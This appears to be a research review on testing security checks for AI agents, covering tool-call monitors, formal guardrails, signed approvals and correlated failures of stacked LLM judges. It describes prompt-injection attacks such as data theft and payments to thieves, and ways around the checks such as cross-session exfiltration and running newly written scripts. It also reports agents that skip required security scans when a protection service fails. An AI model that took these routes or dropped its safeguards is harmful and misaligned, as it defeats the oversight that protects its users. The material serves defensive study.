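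| Indistinguishable situations (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | An honest case and a fraudulent one give the agent the same information | Comparison of confirmed honest and fraudulent cases from a live system, using every check the agent has |

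## Prototypes tested without a language model

A check on an agent's tool calls is ordinary software, so researchers can test it by sending it tool calls directly, without a language model. They can choose the exact input, such as a payment of 900 euros to an unlisted account, and repeat it after every change to the code. If a model generated the call instead, it might word it differently each time or refuse to make it, and the check would not receive the input the test was meant to cover.

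### Treating the agent as already hijacked

Parallax splits an agent into two processes. One contains the language model and can only propose actions. The other checks each proposal and carries out those it allows. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) first tested this design by attacking agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. No attack succeeded, whether the check was on or off and whether or not the prompt contained safety instructions, because the models refused. These runs therefore could not show whether the check added anything. In a brief manual trial, a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files, so designers can't rely on models to refuse.

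Fokou then removed the agent's model and had a program send 280 harmful tool calls directly to the check. This assume-compromise test treats the agent as already hijacked.

The check has four stages. It first applies fixed rules about file paths and types of action, then runs 37 text patterns alongside a small trained classifier. A separate language model, given only the proposed action, evaluates cases that are still unclear and can pass them on to a human, whose answers the test simulated. Although the agent in the test has no language model, the defence still uses one, and it made 73 of the decisions in Fokou's count of 280 blocked attacks.

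| Setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

The default setting skips the classifier for seven types of action, including writing files and sending email. In the stricter setting, the classifier caused 14 of the 18 false alarms because it was trained on injection texts rather than tool calls. The evaluating model caused the other four, which may not recur in another run.

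The three attacks that got through the default setting were a deletion in a temporary folder, a web request that sent data to a plausible address, and `env`, a command that lists a program's settings. The evaluating model classified all three as harmless. Fokou gives the model no information about the user's task so that an attacker can't use that information to manipulate it, but without it the model can't distinguish a routine deletion from sabotage. This is an example of the indistinguishable situations in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem.

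Early tests showed that the policy had no rules for files containing passwords and keys, for certain system files, or for the agent's own internal files. Fokou added rules for these and 17 new attack patterns before obtaining the reported figures, including the 277. These figures describe the repaired policy, so they are weak evidence about attacks that its author has not yet thought of. The early failures are more informative because they refuted the assumption that the policy forbade the harmful calls.

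The check reads the command `python script.py` but not the script itself, so a hijacked agent can still write a malicious script in one action and run it in the next.

### Replaying attacks against a check that remembers

Some attacks consist of actions that are harmless one at a time. An email assistant may need to read confidential documents for one task and write to outsiders for another, but an attacker can combine the two to steal the documents. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a check that keeps a history of the session and allows a tool call only if six conditions hold:

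- The caller has a verified place in the chain of delegation that runs from the user through one or more agents.
- The action lies within the permissions passed down to this caller, stays within the session's budgets, and does not complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
- The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
- An action with a high impact has a single-use approval for exactly these details.
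- The audit log is reachable.
- The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

Muruaga proves two theorems about this check. The first concerns forbidden pairs, which are pairs of action types that may not both occur in a session. Suppose that every outcome the policy prohibits requires at least one forbidden pair, that the set of forbidden pairs stays fixed, and that the check handles calls one at a time. Then no sequence of allowed calls produces a prohibited outcome. This holds because when the agent attempts the second action of a pair, the first is already in the history, so the check refuses the second.

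The other theorem states that delegation never increases the damage an agent can do. If R, A and D are the resources, action types and classes of data that an agent may use, combining two sets of permissions S₁ and S₂ gives

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The theorem requires that delegation never add permissions or remove prohibitions. It also requires each agent to inherit the damage total its predecessors have already used. Suppose an agent has used 0.6 of its damage budget of 1.0 and delegates to a second agent with a budget of 0.9. The second agent inherits the 0.6, so it has 0.3 left. If it started from zero, it would have 0.9 left, which is more than the 0.4 the first agent has.

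Muruaga wrote 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps to test the implementation, and fixed the correct answer for each in advance. The check should allow 23 and refuse 76, and it gave the expected answer in all 99. A program that refused everything would have failed the 23 permitted cases. The expected answers come from the same rules as the code, so the test verifies only that the code follows those rules in these scenarios.

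A harder test used InjecAgent, a public collection of 1,054 simulated prompt injection attacks. Each case contains a record of what the agent has done so far and the tool call the attacker wants it to make next. Without running a model, the program loads the record and reports whether the check would refuse the attacker's call.

| Condition | Data theft succeeds (544 cases) | Direct harm succeeds (510 cases) |
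|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 100% |
| Check with all forbidden pairs | 0% | 60.4% |
| Check with one pair removed | 39.9% | 82.0% |

Data theft takes two steps, reading and sending, so forbidding that pair can stop it. The remaining direct attacks need only one action, of a type the agent is permitted to perform. When the email assistant pays 900 euros to a thief, it performs a permitted type of action with the wrong account number, and Muruaga's check does not examine such details. The theorem excludes these cases because it assumes that every prohibited outcome requires a pair. A designer has to add a check on the contents of each call, such as a list of permitted accounts, to stop these attacks.

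In the last row, leaving a single pair off the list let through about 217 thefts and about 110 more direct attacks, so the check depends heavily on a complete list. The full check must have refused these direct attacks because of what the agent had done earlier in the session, not because the call itself was harmful. It would therefore also refuse a legitimate call of the same type at the same point, which can keep the agent from finishing its task. In live tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the check lowered the share of completed tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

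The drop to zero also depends on sorting every tool into the right type. On another collection, Agent Security Bench, the check stopped all 200 disruptive attacks but only 140 of 200 stealthy ones. The other 60 used two data-export tools that the sorting program had mislabelled as writing data rather than sending it outside. With the correct label, an existing forbidden pair would have blocked both tools.

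Muruaga also ran an assume-compromise test inside a working agent by inserting the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. The test covered 609 combinations from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. All attempts to send data or money out failed, but 18 other attacks succeeded. In 14 of these, the attack was of the same type as the user's task, such as when both wrote a calendar entry. The other four exploited reading followed by deleting, a pair missing from X.

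An attacker can get around the history by reading a document in one session and sending it in the next, because the history covers only one session. The model predicts that this attack will succeed. Muruaga included it among 23 attacks he designed himself and reports that all 23 turned out as the model predicted.

### Results that follow by construction

Some test results are guaranteed unless the code has a bug. When Fokou switched the check off, all 280 attacks succeeded because the test program executed every call it was given. Fokou also concludes that safety instructions in a prompt offer no protection once the agent is hijacked, but this follows from how the test is defined, since it contains no model to process the instructions. Such results can expose bugs, but they are not evidence about agents.

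Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this limit of their own experiments in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*. In their system, the agent must state each action in a fixed format, which a program translates into a logical formula. A solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, then tests whether the action is consistent with the current state and a list of safety axioms. If it isn't, the action does not run. The theorem is proved by induction. The system starts in a state that satisfies the axioms, and every permitted action leads to another such state, so every reachable state satisfies them. The proof assumes that all actions pass through the solver, that nobody can alter the axioms, and that an executed action does exactly what its formula describes.

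One of their two test scenarios is a series of bank transfers. Let o be the total sent so far, ℓ the daily limit and p the agent's level of privilege. At the start o = 0, ℓ = 500 and p = 1. The axioms are:

o ≤ ℓ
if ℓ ≠ 500, then p ≥ 10

An attacker who splits 600 into three transfers of 200 gets the first two through. The third would make o = 600, which contradicts the first axiom, so the solver blocks it. An attempt to raise the limit contradicts the second axiom, because the agent's privilege is only 1. The solver would give the same answers to any agent that made these requests.

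Wu and colleagues connected language models to this system. With each of the five models that produced valid runs, the system blocked every attack and no legitimate transfers. They describe the cases as illustrations of a mechanism, not as a statistical measurement of security. The outcome of their comparison with another defence, however, was not fixed in advance. In that defence, a language model judged the same kinds of transfer, and its accuracy ranged from 43.3% to 100% depending on the model.

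In the other scenario, an agent running on Kimi k2.5 tried across 12 rounds to move confidential data from an internal network to the internet. It read the data in round six. The system then marked the session as tainted, and an axiom barred tainted sessions from the public network. The agent tried other routes and then gave up, calling the situation a catch-22. A single run shows how the axioms combine, but it is little evidence of whether another agent would find a route that the axioms don't block.

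Such routes are easy to construct. A single transfer of 450 to a thief satisfies both axioms of the banking example. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof rules out only violations of the axioms that someone has written down.

The assumption about translation can also fail. The solver permits an action if at least one way of filling in the unstated values satisfies the axioms. If the format for transfers left out the currency, the solver could pick a currency that keeps the total under the limit while the bank used a different one. Someone therefore has to confirm that each format specifies every value the axioms depend on. Wu and colleagues keep the list of actions short so that people can inspect every translation by hand.

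### Searching every state of a small model

In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) exhaustively searches the formal model of a check that gives each request a risk score. The score adds a number for the type of action to a number for the resource. For example, a financial action counts 35 and a sensitive resource adds 15. The check approves requests that score up to 39, refers those from 40 to 69 for review, and denies any that score higher. Repeated requests raise the score, and three denials within ten minutes start a cooling-off period in which the check denies all the agent's requests.

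Fernandez describes this check in TLA+, a language for specifying a system's possible states and the steps between them. A program called TLC then visits the states the system can reach and tests whether stated properties hold in all of them. The code an organisation would run is a separate reference implementation, which Fernandez wrote in the programming language Go.

A table matches the model's variables to those in the Go code, for instance `risk_score` to the field `RSFinal`. A test runner also sends the Go code five short sequences of requests, such as three denials followed by a fourth request that the cooling-off period must block, and the code passed all five. Another 73 test cases check individual parts of the protocol. This link is much looser than the one Garby and colleagues established, a proof that their interpreter matches their theory on all inputs. The table, the tests and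 the search of the model would not reveal a bug that appears only in an untested sequence.

Some of the properties that TLC confirmed in the basic model were bound to hold. One is that the same action on the same resource always gets the same score. Fernandez notes that this "holds by construction", because the score depends only on the action and the resource. Another is that approved requests never score above 39, which must also hold because the model approves a request only if its score is below 40.

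The extended model includes the history of requests, so its properties are less obvious. With one agent and a history of at most seven requests, TLC found 3,147,864 distinct states, none of which violated the 11 safety properties. The model also satisfied four properties about what must eventually happen, for instance that the check eventually denies an agent that floods it with requests.

The limits that make a search finite can distort its result. Fernandez next gave two agents a shared history limited to six entries, with a rule that takes effect once an agent has made four requests. If each agent makes three, the history is full and neither reaches four, so the rule never applies. TLC reported that one of the properties about eventual behaviour had failed, but it ran out of memory before it could produce the steps that led to the failure. Fernandez attributes the failure to the short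 history, not to the protocol.

A run with a history of 11 entries visited 4,294,930,695 distinct states in ten and a half hours and found no safety violation, but it stopped early because the disk was full. The unvisited states could still contain a violation, so safety remains unproved for two agents with this longer history, as do the properties about eventual behaviour.

The model also omits two parts of the real check's risk score, and its count of requests never falls, whereas the real check counts only recent ones. Fernandez found one flaw by running the Go code. In version 2.0 of the scoring rules, an agent that made many harmless requests in one context raised its risk score in an unrelated one, so the check denied requests it should have allowed. TLC had found no error in the model of this version because it tests only the properties it is given, and these did not rule out needless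 denials. Version 3.0 counts requests separately for each combination of agent, action and resource.

### Valid proofs of false claims

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that act only on a signed proof. In its example, an agent may pay a 100-dollar expense claim if two of three designated parties have signed a statement that the claim is approved. Before paying, the tool checks that the signatures are genuine and recent, that they refer to this claim and this payment, and that enough different parties have signed. Even if all these checks work perfectly, the tool can still accept a signed statement that is false.

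Let 𝒬 be the collection of all groups of signers whose joint approval is sufficient. Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the size of the smallest such group:

κ = min |Q|, over all groups Q in 𝒬.

To produce a valid proof of a false claim, an attacker must compromise at least one signer if a single signature is enough, and at least two under the two-of-three rule. This assumes that each signer controls their own credentials, that honest signers don't endorse unsupported false claims, and that the tool can't look up the truth. If two signers share a password, an attacker who steals it compromises both, so one theft is enough to satisfy the two-of-three rule.

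Zhu and colleagues used language models to request the payments, which let them record requests and executed payments separately. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. The tool carried out none of these requests, which, as Zhu and colleagues point out, follows from how they built it. Only the request rates measure the models' behavior. A test that recorded only completed actions would have missed these requests and made both models look safe.

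In a separate test with Llama, a false claim carrying a valid proof from compromised signers could pass the check. The tool verifies that the right parties approved the claim, but it cannot verify whether they told the truth. Even if a false claim passes, a payment goes out only if the model requests it. When one signature was enough, Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the payment for a false claim when no signer was compromised, but chose it in 40% of cases when one was.

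### When the protection service fails

All these results assume that the check runs. But many agents are supposed to start the check themselves. Their instructions tell them to scan a file before uploading it, but the upload tool also works without a scan. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the scan fails. They had to use language models in this experiment because the result depends on what the agent does next.

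In Ma and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can make a protection service fail temporarily, for example by using up a request quota shared by several applications. The attacker can't change the agent's instructions or tools and doesn't inject text. The experiment covered seven models and 12 task templates in three areas: changing files, which required a backup; uploading files, which required a scan; and querying databases, which required an access check. They ran 756 trials and counted a loss of protection whenever an agent went on to perform the sensitive action without the required safeguard. They separately counted runs in which an agent skipped the safeguard from the start.

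When the faults targeted the protection service, agents lost protection in 41 of 249 runs that ended normally (16.5%). With random faults, they lost it in 9 of 247 (3.6%). In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed its task, so a test that scored only completion would have counted them as successes. In a follow-up experiment, agents in 68 runs kept planning an unprotected action after receiving an authentic message that the safeguard was not in place.

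These results refute the assumption that an agent will reliably carry out its own security steps. They don't refute complete mediation for a system whose upload tool rejects any file without a valid scan, because the agent can't skip a check that the tool performs. All the runs come from only 12 templates, so the exact rates are less certain than one would expect from the number of runs.

Ma and colleagues then moved the requirement into the software that executes the action. Their system, ARGUS, records the safeguards that each action needs and checks for evidence of them immediately before the action runs. The evidence applies to one version of a file, so a scan no longer counts if the file changes afterward. In a separate experiment with 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred without enforcement, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with it. The design guarantees this absence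 of losses under enforcement as long as every route to the action passes through ARGUS.

The effect on ordinary work was less predictable. Blocking an action can leave the task unfinished, so one version of ARGUS also helped the agent find a permitted alternative. When services failed, this help raised DeepSeek Flash's rate of completing tasks with protection intact by 22.2 percentage points over blocking alone, but the benefit differed between models. Ma and colleagues also ran 448 scripted cases, including payments, to examine permissions that change partway through a task. When the system rechecked permissions at the moment of execution, it rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated permissions.

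A check can depend on a service that fails, so its designer has to decide what the check does when that happens. Muruaga's check refuses every action while the audit log is unreachable, which is safe but lets anyone who can disable the log stop the agent's work. Parallax limits its evaluating model to 100 calls a day by default, so that an attacker can't overload it, and relies on the earlier stages once the limit is reached. Fokou considers those stages safe on their own, but the evaluating model made 73 of the 280 blocking decisions. Only a run with that model switched off could show how many of those attacks the other stages would have stopped.

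## Numerical simulations that build in the assumption they test

A numerical simulation contains only formulas, whereas a prototype at least runs the code of a check. The researcher specifies how often each error occurs and how the errors depend on one another, and a program draws random numbers that follow those rules and counts the outcomes. If one of the rules is the assumption in question, we can't learn from the counts whether it is true. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, ran a simulation of this kind and then repeated the test with a language model, so we can compare the formulas' predictions with the model's behavior.

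### Many reports from one source

Suppose the email assistant receives a letter with new bank details for the plumber. It asks ten other agents whether the change is genuine, and all ten say yes. Their agreement is strong evidence if each agent checked a different source, but if they all read the same forged letter, the assistant has only one piece of evidence, repeated ten times. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many, and Bara extends this idea from identities to evidence.

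Let θ be the truth, R the reports already received and Z a new one. Z is an epistemic Sybil if

I(θ; Z | R) = 0,

where I is the information that Z adds about θ for someone who already has R. The wording of Z doesn't matter, and neither does the identity of the agent that wrote it. Such reports can arise without an attacker, for example when one agent passes a document to several others and collects their summaries. With an attacker, the damage can last. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents could recover facts by pooling their evidence, but one deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence substantially undermined this. Honest agents sometimes went on relaying the false evidence after the deceiver had left.

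An assistant that sees only the reports can't always tell copies from independent confirmation. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that two agents both answer yes, and that each is right 70% of the time. If the second agent copied the first, the probability that yes is correct is 0.7. If the two err independently, it is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.845. Any single probability the assistant gives is wrong by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases. A record of where each report came from can separate the cases, just as extra information can separate the plumber from the thief in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem.

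### The shared-source model

Reports that share a source can still add information. If ten agents read the same long document and each makes its own mistakes, the average of their answers may be more accurate than any single answer. Bara's model describes numerical estimates that are partly independent in this way.

Let θ be the true value, such as a company's revenue. A document states it with a source error ε, which has variance s². Agent i reads the document and adds a reading error ηᵢ, which has variance v²:

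Rᵢ = θ + ε + ηᵢ.

The average of m reports is θ + ε plus the average of the reading errors. If the reading errors are independent of one another and of ε, the variance of this average around the truth is

s² + v²/m.

Averaging more reports shrinks only the second term, because every report contains the same ε. Someone who treated the reports as independent would instead calculate (s² + v²)/m, which shrinks towards zero.

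With s² = v² = 1 and 32 reports, the actual variance of the average is 1.03, which is 16.5 times the assumed variance of 0.0625. The 32 reports are therefore only as informative as 32/16.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. Adding more reports can't raise this number above 2, because a single report has a variance of 2 and the variance of the average can't fall below s² = 1.

### What the simulation computed

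Bara simulated this model with s² = v² = 1 and drew θ from a normal distribution with variance 1. For each setting, the program generated 60,000 sets of reports and combined each set in two ways, once with the correct formula for a shared source and once as if the reports were independent. Both methods produced a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of cases.

| Reports from one source | Coverage with the correct formula | Coverage assuming independence |
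|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| 4 | 94.9% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 95.0% | 68.6% |
| 16 | 95.0% | 52.1% |
| 32 | 95.0% | 38.1% |

The last figure can be calculated without a simulation. The method that assumes independence gives the average of the 32 reports a weight of 16/17 and its starting assumption about θ a weight of 1/17. It calculates a standard deviation of 1/√17, so its interval extends about 0.475 on either side of the estimate. The estimate's real error has a variance of (1/17)² + (16/17)² × 33/32, or 0.917, and so a standard deviation of 0.958. A normally distributed error with that standard deviation is within 0.475 of zero 38.0% of the time, which matches the simulated 38.1% to within sampling error.

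This kind of agreement is evidence that the code is right. Suppose a programmer mistakenly drew a new source error for every report. The reports would then be independent, and the programmer could detect the bug from either method's coverage. The method that assumes independence would keep its 95% coverage, while the intervals from the supposedly correct formula would be too wide and would contain the truth more than 99% of the time.

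The formulas also show which parameters matter. If the variance of a single report stays at 2 but the source accounts for only 5% of it instead of half, coverage under the independence assumption is about 79% with 32 reports. A small shared error can therefore make the intervals unreliable when there are many reports. This is useful to a designer who doesn't know the exact value of s², but it doesn't show whether real agents have any shared error.

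Bara says the simulation is "not empirical evidence", because he imposed the dependence between reports instead of measuring it. He calls this step validation, but it is verification of the code. He uses it to check the implementation, to show that even a minimal model can produce large errors, and to supply predictions for the experiment that follows.

### Using one model to make and read the data

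*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives statisticians a systematic version of this check. The tester draws a true value from the distribution assumed at the start, generates data from it with the assumed model, and runs the program under test on those data. The program returns a set of plausible values, and the tester records where the true value ranks among them. If the program is correct, each rank should occur about equally often over many repetitions. If the true value ranks near the top or bottom too often, the program may be producing ranges that are too narrow. On a single data set, a correct program can miss badly and a faulty one can look successful because its ranges are very wide, so the test needs many repetitions.

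Talts and colleagues describe their check as "limited exclusively to the computational aspect" of an analysis. A program can pass this check even if the assumed model is nothing like the system it should describe, because the test data never come from that system.

Inverse problems involve inferring a hidden object from signals such as reflected waves. A test of a solution method is called an inverse crime when the same model generates and interprets the data. David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term and warned that such tests succeed trivially. Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, objects that they can still produce unexpected results. In his example, the task is to locate a mirror from one reflected wave. Positions half a wavelength apart produce the same reflection, so the calculation returns infinitely many answers even though the model is exactly right. A measurement at another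 frequency can single out the true position.

A circular test can expose a flaw in a method as well as a bug in its code. If a method can't recover the answer when every assumption holds, there is no reason to expect it to when some of them fail. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Electrical impedance tomography (EIT) reconstructs the conductivity inside an object from electrical measurements. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* treats a test on data generated with the same model used for reconstruction as a diagnostic for the program, and recommends generating the data with an independent model at the next stage.

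*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) represents an agent as a chain of states, such as steps in a task, with a fixed probability for each move between them. A formula gives the probability that the agent eventually succeeds. The paper compared the formula's results with 100,000 simulated runs on each of 2,500 randomly generated chains. It presents the simulation as a check on the formula, not as an estimate of agents' reliability. Records of real runs are needed to test whether a real agent moves between states with fixed probabilities.

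### The same test with a language model

For his next experiment, Bara took the reading errors from a small language model. He generated short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier quarter. The model had to work out the total, which the memo didn't state. Because the companies were invented, the model couldn't know their revenue from its training. As a check, Bara also asked the model for estimates based on the company's name alone, and these had no useful relation to the true values.

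The experiment still imposed part of the dependence. Bara drew each company's true revenue from a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, then made the memo's total differ from it by a random amount with standard deviation 50. The source variance s² was therefore close to 2,500 by design. Only the reading errors, and any relation among them, came from the model.

He used 100 companies to estimate the parameters and 300 others for evaluation, and fixed the design of the main comparisons before collecting the evaluation data. Intervals calculated by assuming independence contained the true value in 94.0% of cases with one report per memo, but in 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo. With 32 reports, the typical error was about 5.5 times the standard deviation that the method calculated.

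A companion experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With a single memo, coverage was 40.0% for the method that assumed independence and 86.0% for the one that used the shared-source formula. With 16 memos, one per report, both reached 92.7%. The overconfidence therefore came from the shared memo, not the number of reports. Bara generated the errors in different memos about a company independently. Real documents may repeat one another's mistakes, and the experiment doesn't measure how often they do.

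### A prediction that failed

The shared-source formula did better than the independence assumption, but its coverage also drifted down, from 94.0% to 85.0%. The reason is in the variance of the average report. On the 100 calibration companies, Bara estimated s² = 2,518.7 and v² = 5,107.8. The formula s² + v²/m then predicts

one report: 2,518.7 + 5,107.8 ≈ 7,627
32 reports: 2,518.7 + 5,107.8/32 ≈ 2,678.

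On the evaluation companies, the variance fell from 9,177 for one report to 7,510 for the average of 32, a much smaller reduction than the model predicted. For every number of reports above one, the prediction lay outside the range of values compatible with the data.

The false assumption was that the agents make independent reading errors. If copies of one model tend to misread a memo in the same way, part of the reading error is common to all of them and averaging can't remove it. Let γ be the correlation between the reading errors of two reports on the same memo. The variance of the average becomes

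s² + γv² + (1 − γ)v²/m.

γ can be estimated from how much the reports on one memo differ. An error they all share doesn't make them differ, so their variance around their own average reflects only (1 − γ)v². On the calibration companies, this variance was about 28% of v², which gives γ = 0.719.

| Reports averaged | Predicted with independent reading errors | Predicted with γ = 0.719 | Measured |
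|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,627 | 7,627 | 9,177 |
| 32 | 2,678 | 6,236 | 7,510 |

The new prediction is compatible with the data for all six numbers of reports that Bara tried, although the measured variance is about 20% higher than predicted at both ends of the table. Including the correlation brings the predicted fall much closer to the measured one. The fall was 1,667 in the data, 1,390 in the new prediction and 4,948 in the old one. Intervals based on the new formula contained the true value in 94.0% to 95.3% of cases.

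Under the original formula, unlimited readings of one memo are worth about three reports on separate memos. Correcting for the correlation lowers this to about 1.2, so all the agents after the first together add only about a fifth of an independent report.

Bara calls this step exploratory. His theory already included the formula with correlated errors, and he estimated γ without using the evaluation companies. But he decided to test this formula only after seeing the simpler one fail on those companies. A researcher who looks for a repair after a failure can pick whichever one fits, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance. Testing the same formula and γ on new companies would remove this doubt.

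No number of simulation runs with the original formula could have revealed the failure. If Bara had put 2,518.7 and 5,107.8 into his simulation, it would have returned a variance near 2,678 for 32 reports, and more runs would only have made this figure more precise. It would also have predicted that intervals assuming independence contain the truth about 45% of the time, but the measured rate was 26.3%. The simulation correctly showed that ignoring a shared source causes overconfidence, but it would have understated how much.

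### Wording and true source

If shared sources cause overconfidence, a designer might try to detect them by grouping similar reports and counting each group once. Bara tested this on 200 companies with four reports each. Each company's four reports came from either one memo or four, and their explanations were worded either alike or differently. An earlier version asked the model to write in different styles, but this changed the accuracy of its estimates. The final version instead used a separate program to replace each explanation with template text, leaving the estimate unchanged.

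Changing the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Changing the number of memos from one to four raised it by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. When reports on a single memo had different wording, the method counted them as separate evidence, and the coverage of its intervals fell by 12.5 percentage points compared with the same estimates in matching wording. Adjusting the similarity threshold didn't help, because at every setting the method either merged at least 84.6% of pairs from different memos or split at least 84.6% of pairs from the same memo.

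The negligible effect of the true source was largely built into this test. The program that supplied the wording never read the reports, so the text contained almost nothing that a method could have used to infer the memo. Real explanations may quote figures or phrases that reveal their source. The experiment does show how much misleading wording can harm this method, and an attacker would have a reason to supply it. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tested systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and found that varied passages supporting one false answer misled a model more often than near-identical copies did.

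### How far the measured dependence applies

The value 0.719 comes from one small model and one kind of arithmetic problem. Bara attributes the correlation to the agents sharing a model, but some memos may contain harder sums that any model would tend to get wrong. Telling these explanations apart requires testing several models on the same memos. Bara tried a larger model but couldn't control the randomness of its replies, so he couldn't get the repeated independent samples he needed.

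Using models from different companies may not remove the correlation. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, although each judge was right more than 90% of the time. Ten judgments from smaller models (five models with two prompts each) were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

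Bara's agents also never communicated with one another. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of a model private briefings about a budget and let them talk for 30 rounds. The copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire then shifted more than those of copies that got the same briefings but did not talk. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an experimenter should count each interacting group as one observation.

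The reading errors in Bara's data also had heavy tails. About 1.2% lay more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% in a normal distribution. All of his formulas assume normal errors, so they understate the chance of an extreme mistake.

The experiment's most important omission for security is an attacker. Its memos were wrong by a random amount that averaged zero. Someone who forges an invoice chooses the error and can make it far larger than s² would lead us to expect. A formula that accounts for shared sources would stop 32 agents from making the forgery look better supported, but it would still treat the forged figure as an honest measurement with an ordinary error.

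### Independence as a baseline

A simulation that assumes independence can help test that assumption if the researcher compares its results with real data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. It then simulated how a majority vote would perform if each model kept its own error rates but erred independently. The simulation also accounted for some questions being harder than others.

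The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, and the real panel 72.0%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors were independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. This comparison tests the independence assumption because the real votes could show that it is false. The same comparison works for two security checks run in sequence.

### Bounds that hold for any dependence

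When measurements aren't available, a designer can calculate the worst case. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent about to send text based on two earlier messages. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of containing confidential information and the second a 0.25 probability. A simulation that draws the two independently gives a probability of 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59, that at least one is confidential. Depending on how the two are related, the true probability can range from 0.45, if the second message is confidential only when the first is, to 0.70, if they are never both confidential. A monitor that blocks text when the risk is above 0.6 would let this text through if it relied on the simulation, even though the risk might be 0.70.

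Their monitor uses an upper bound that holds for every possible relation between the errors. Calculating the exact worst case takes time that grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts, so they use a faster approximation that can overstate the risk but never understate it. As a result, the monitor may block some harmless actions. The bound depends on the individual probabilities being right. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change how often the classifier fails, and they treat validating that assumption as out of scope.

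## Measuring whether stacked defences fail independently

Developers often put several checks in front of an agent's tools because they expect the miss rates to multiply, as they would for the email assistant's filter and reviewer if the two failed independently. Researchers can test this expectation by sending the same harmful actions to every check and counting how many get past all of them.

### Two pairs of checks on the same actions

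Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran this test on 1,119 proposed agent actions from three collections. Of these, 560 are labelled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow, and 180 as actions that call for a warning. The experiment does not run an agent. Like Fokou's test, it assumes the agent has already been hijacked.

The stack has five layers. One is a set of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, Yang's security system for agents. The other four are language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each judge reads the proposed action and returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". In the figures below, a layer misses a harmful action if it allows the action or only warns about it.

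The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, while Haiku and Opus missed 10.5% each.

| Pair | Joint misses predicted by multiplication | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% (about 6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rule layer and Opus | 1.4% (about 8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Multiplying miss rates is roughly accurate for the rule layer and Opus, but not for the two judges, Opus and Haiku. Opus missed 59 harmful actions, and Haiku missed 29 of those, or 49%, compared with its overall miss rate of 10.5%. The rule layer missed 7 of the 59, or 12%, which is close to its overall rate.

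### The multiplication-equivalent number of layers

Yang expresses these results as a number of independent layers. Let P be the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, and let g be the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. If n independent layers each missed a share g, they would jointly miss gⁿ. Setting gⁿ = P and solving for n gives the multiplication-equivalent number of layers:

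n = ln P / ln g.

For Haiku and Opus, g = 0.1054 and P = 29/560 = 0.0518, so

n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 2.961/2.250 ≈ 1.32.

For the rule layer and Opus, g = √(0.1339 × 0.1054) = 0.1188 and P = 7/560 = 0.0125, so

n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.1188 = 4.382/2.130 ≈ 2.06.

Two judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rule layer with a judge is equivalent to about two. The second value is slightly above 2 because seven actions got past both layers instead of the predicted eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

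The measure has a floor, the value it takes when the layers overlap as much as possible. Layers can't jointly miss more actions than the most accurate one misses alone, so

n ≥ ln(lowest single miss rate) / ln g.

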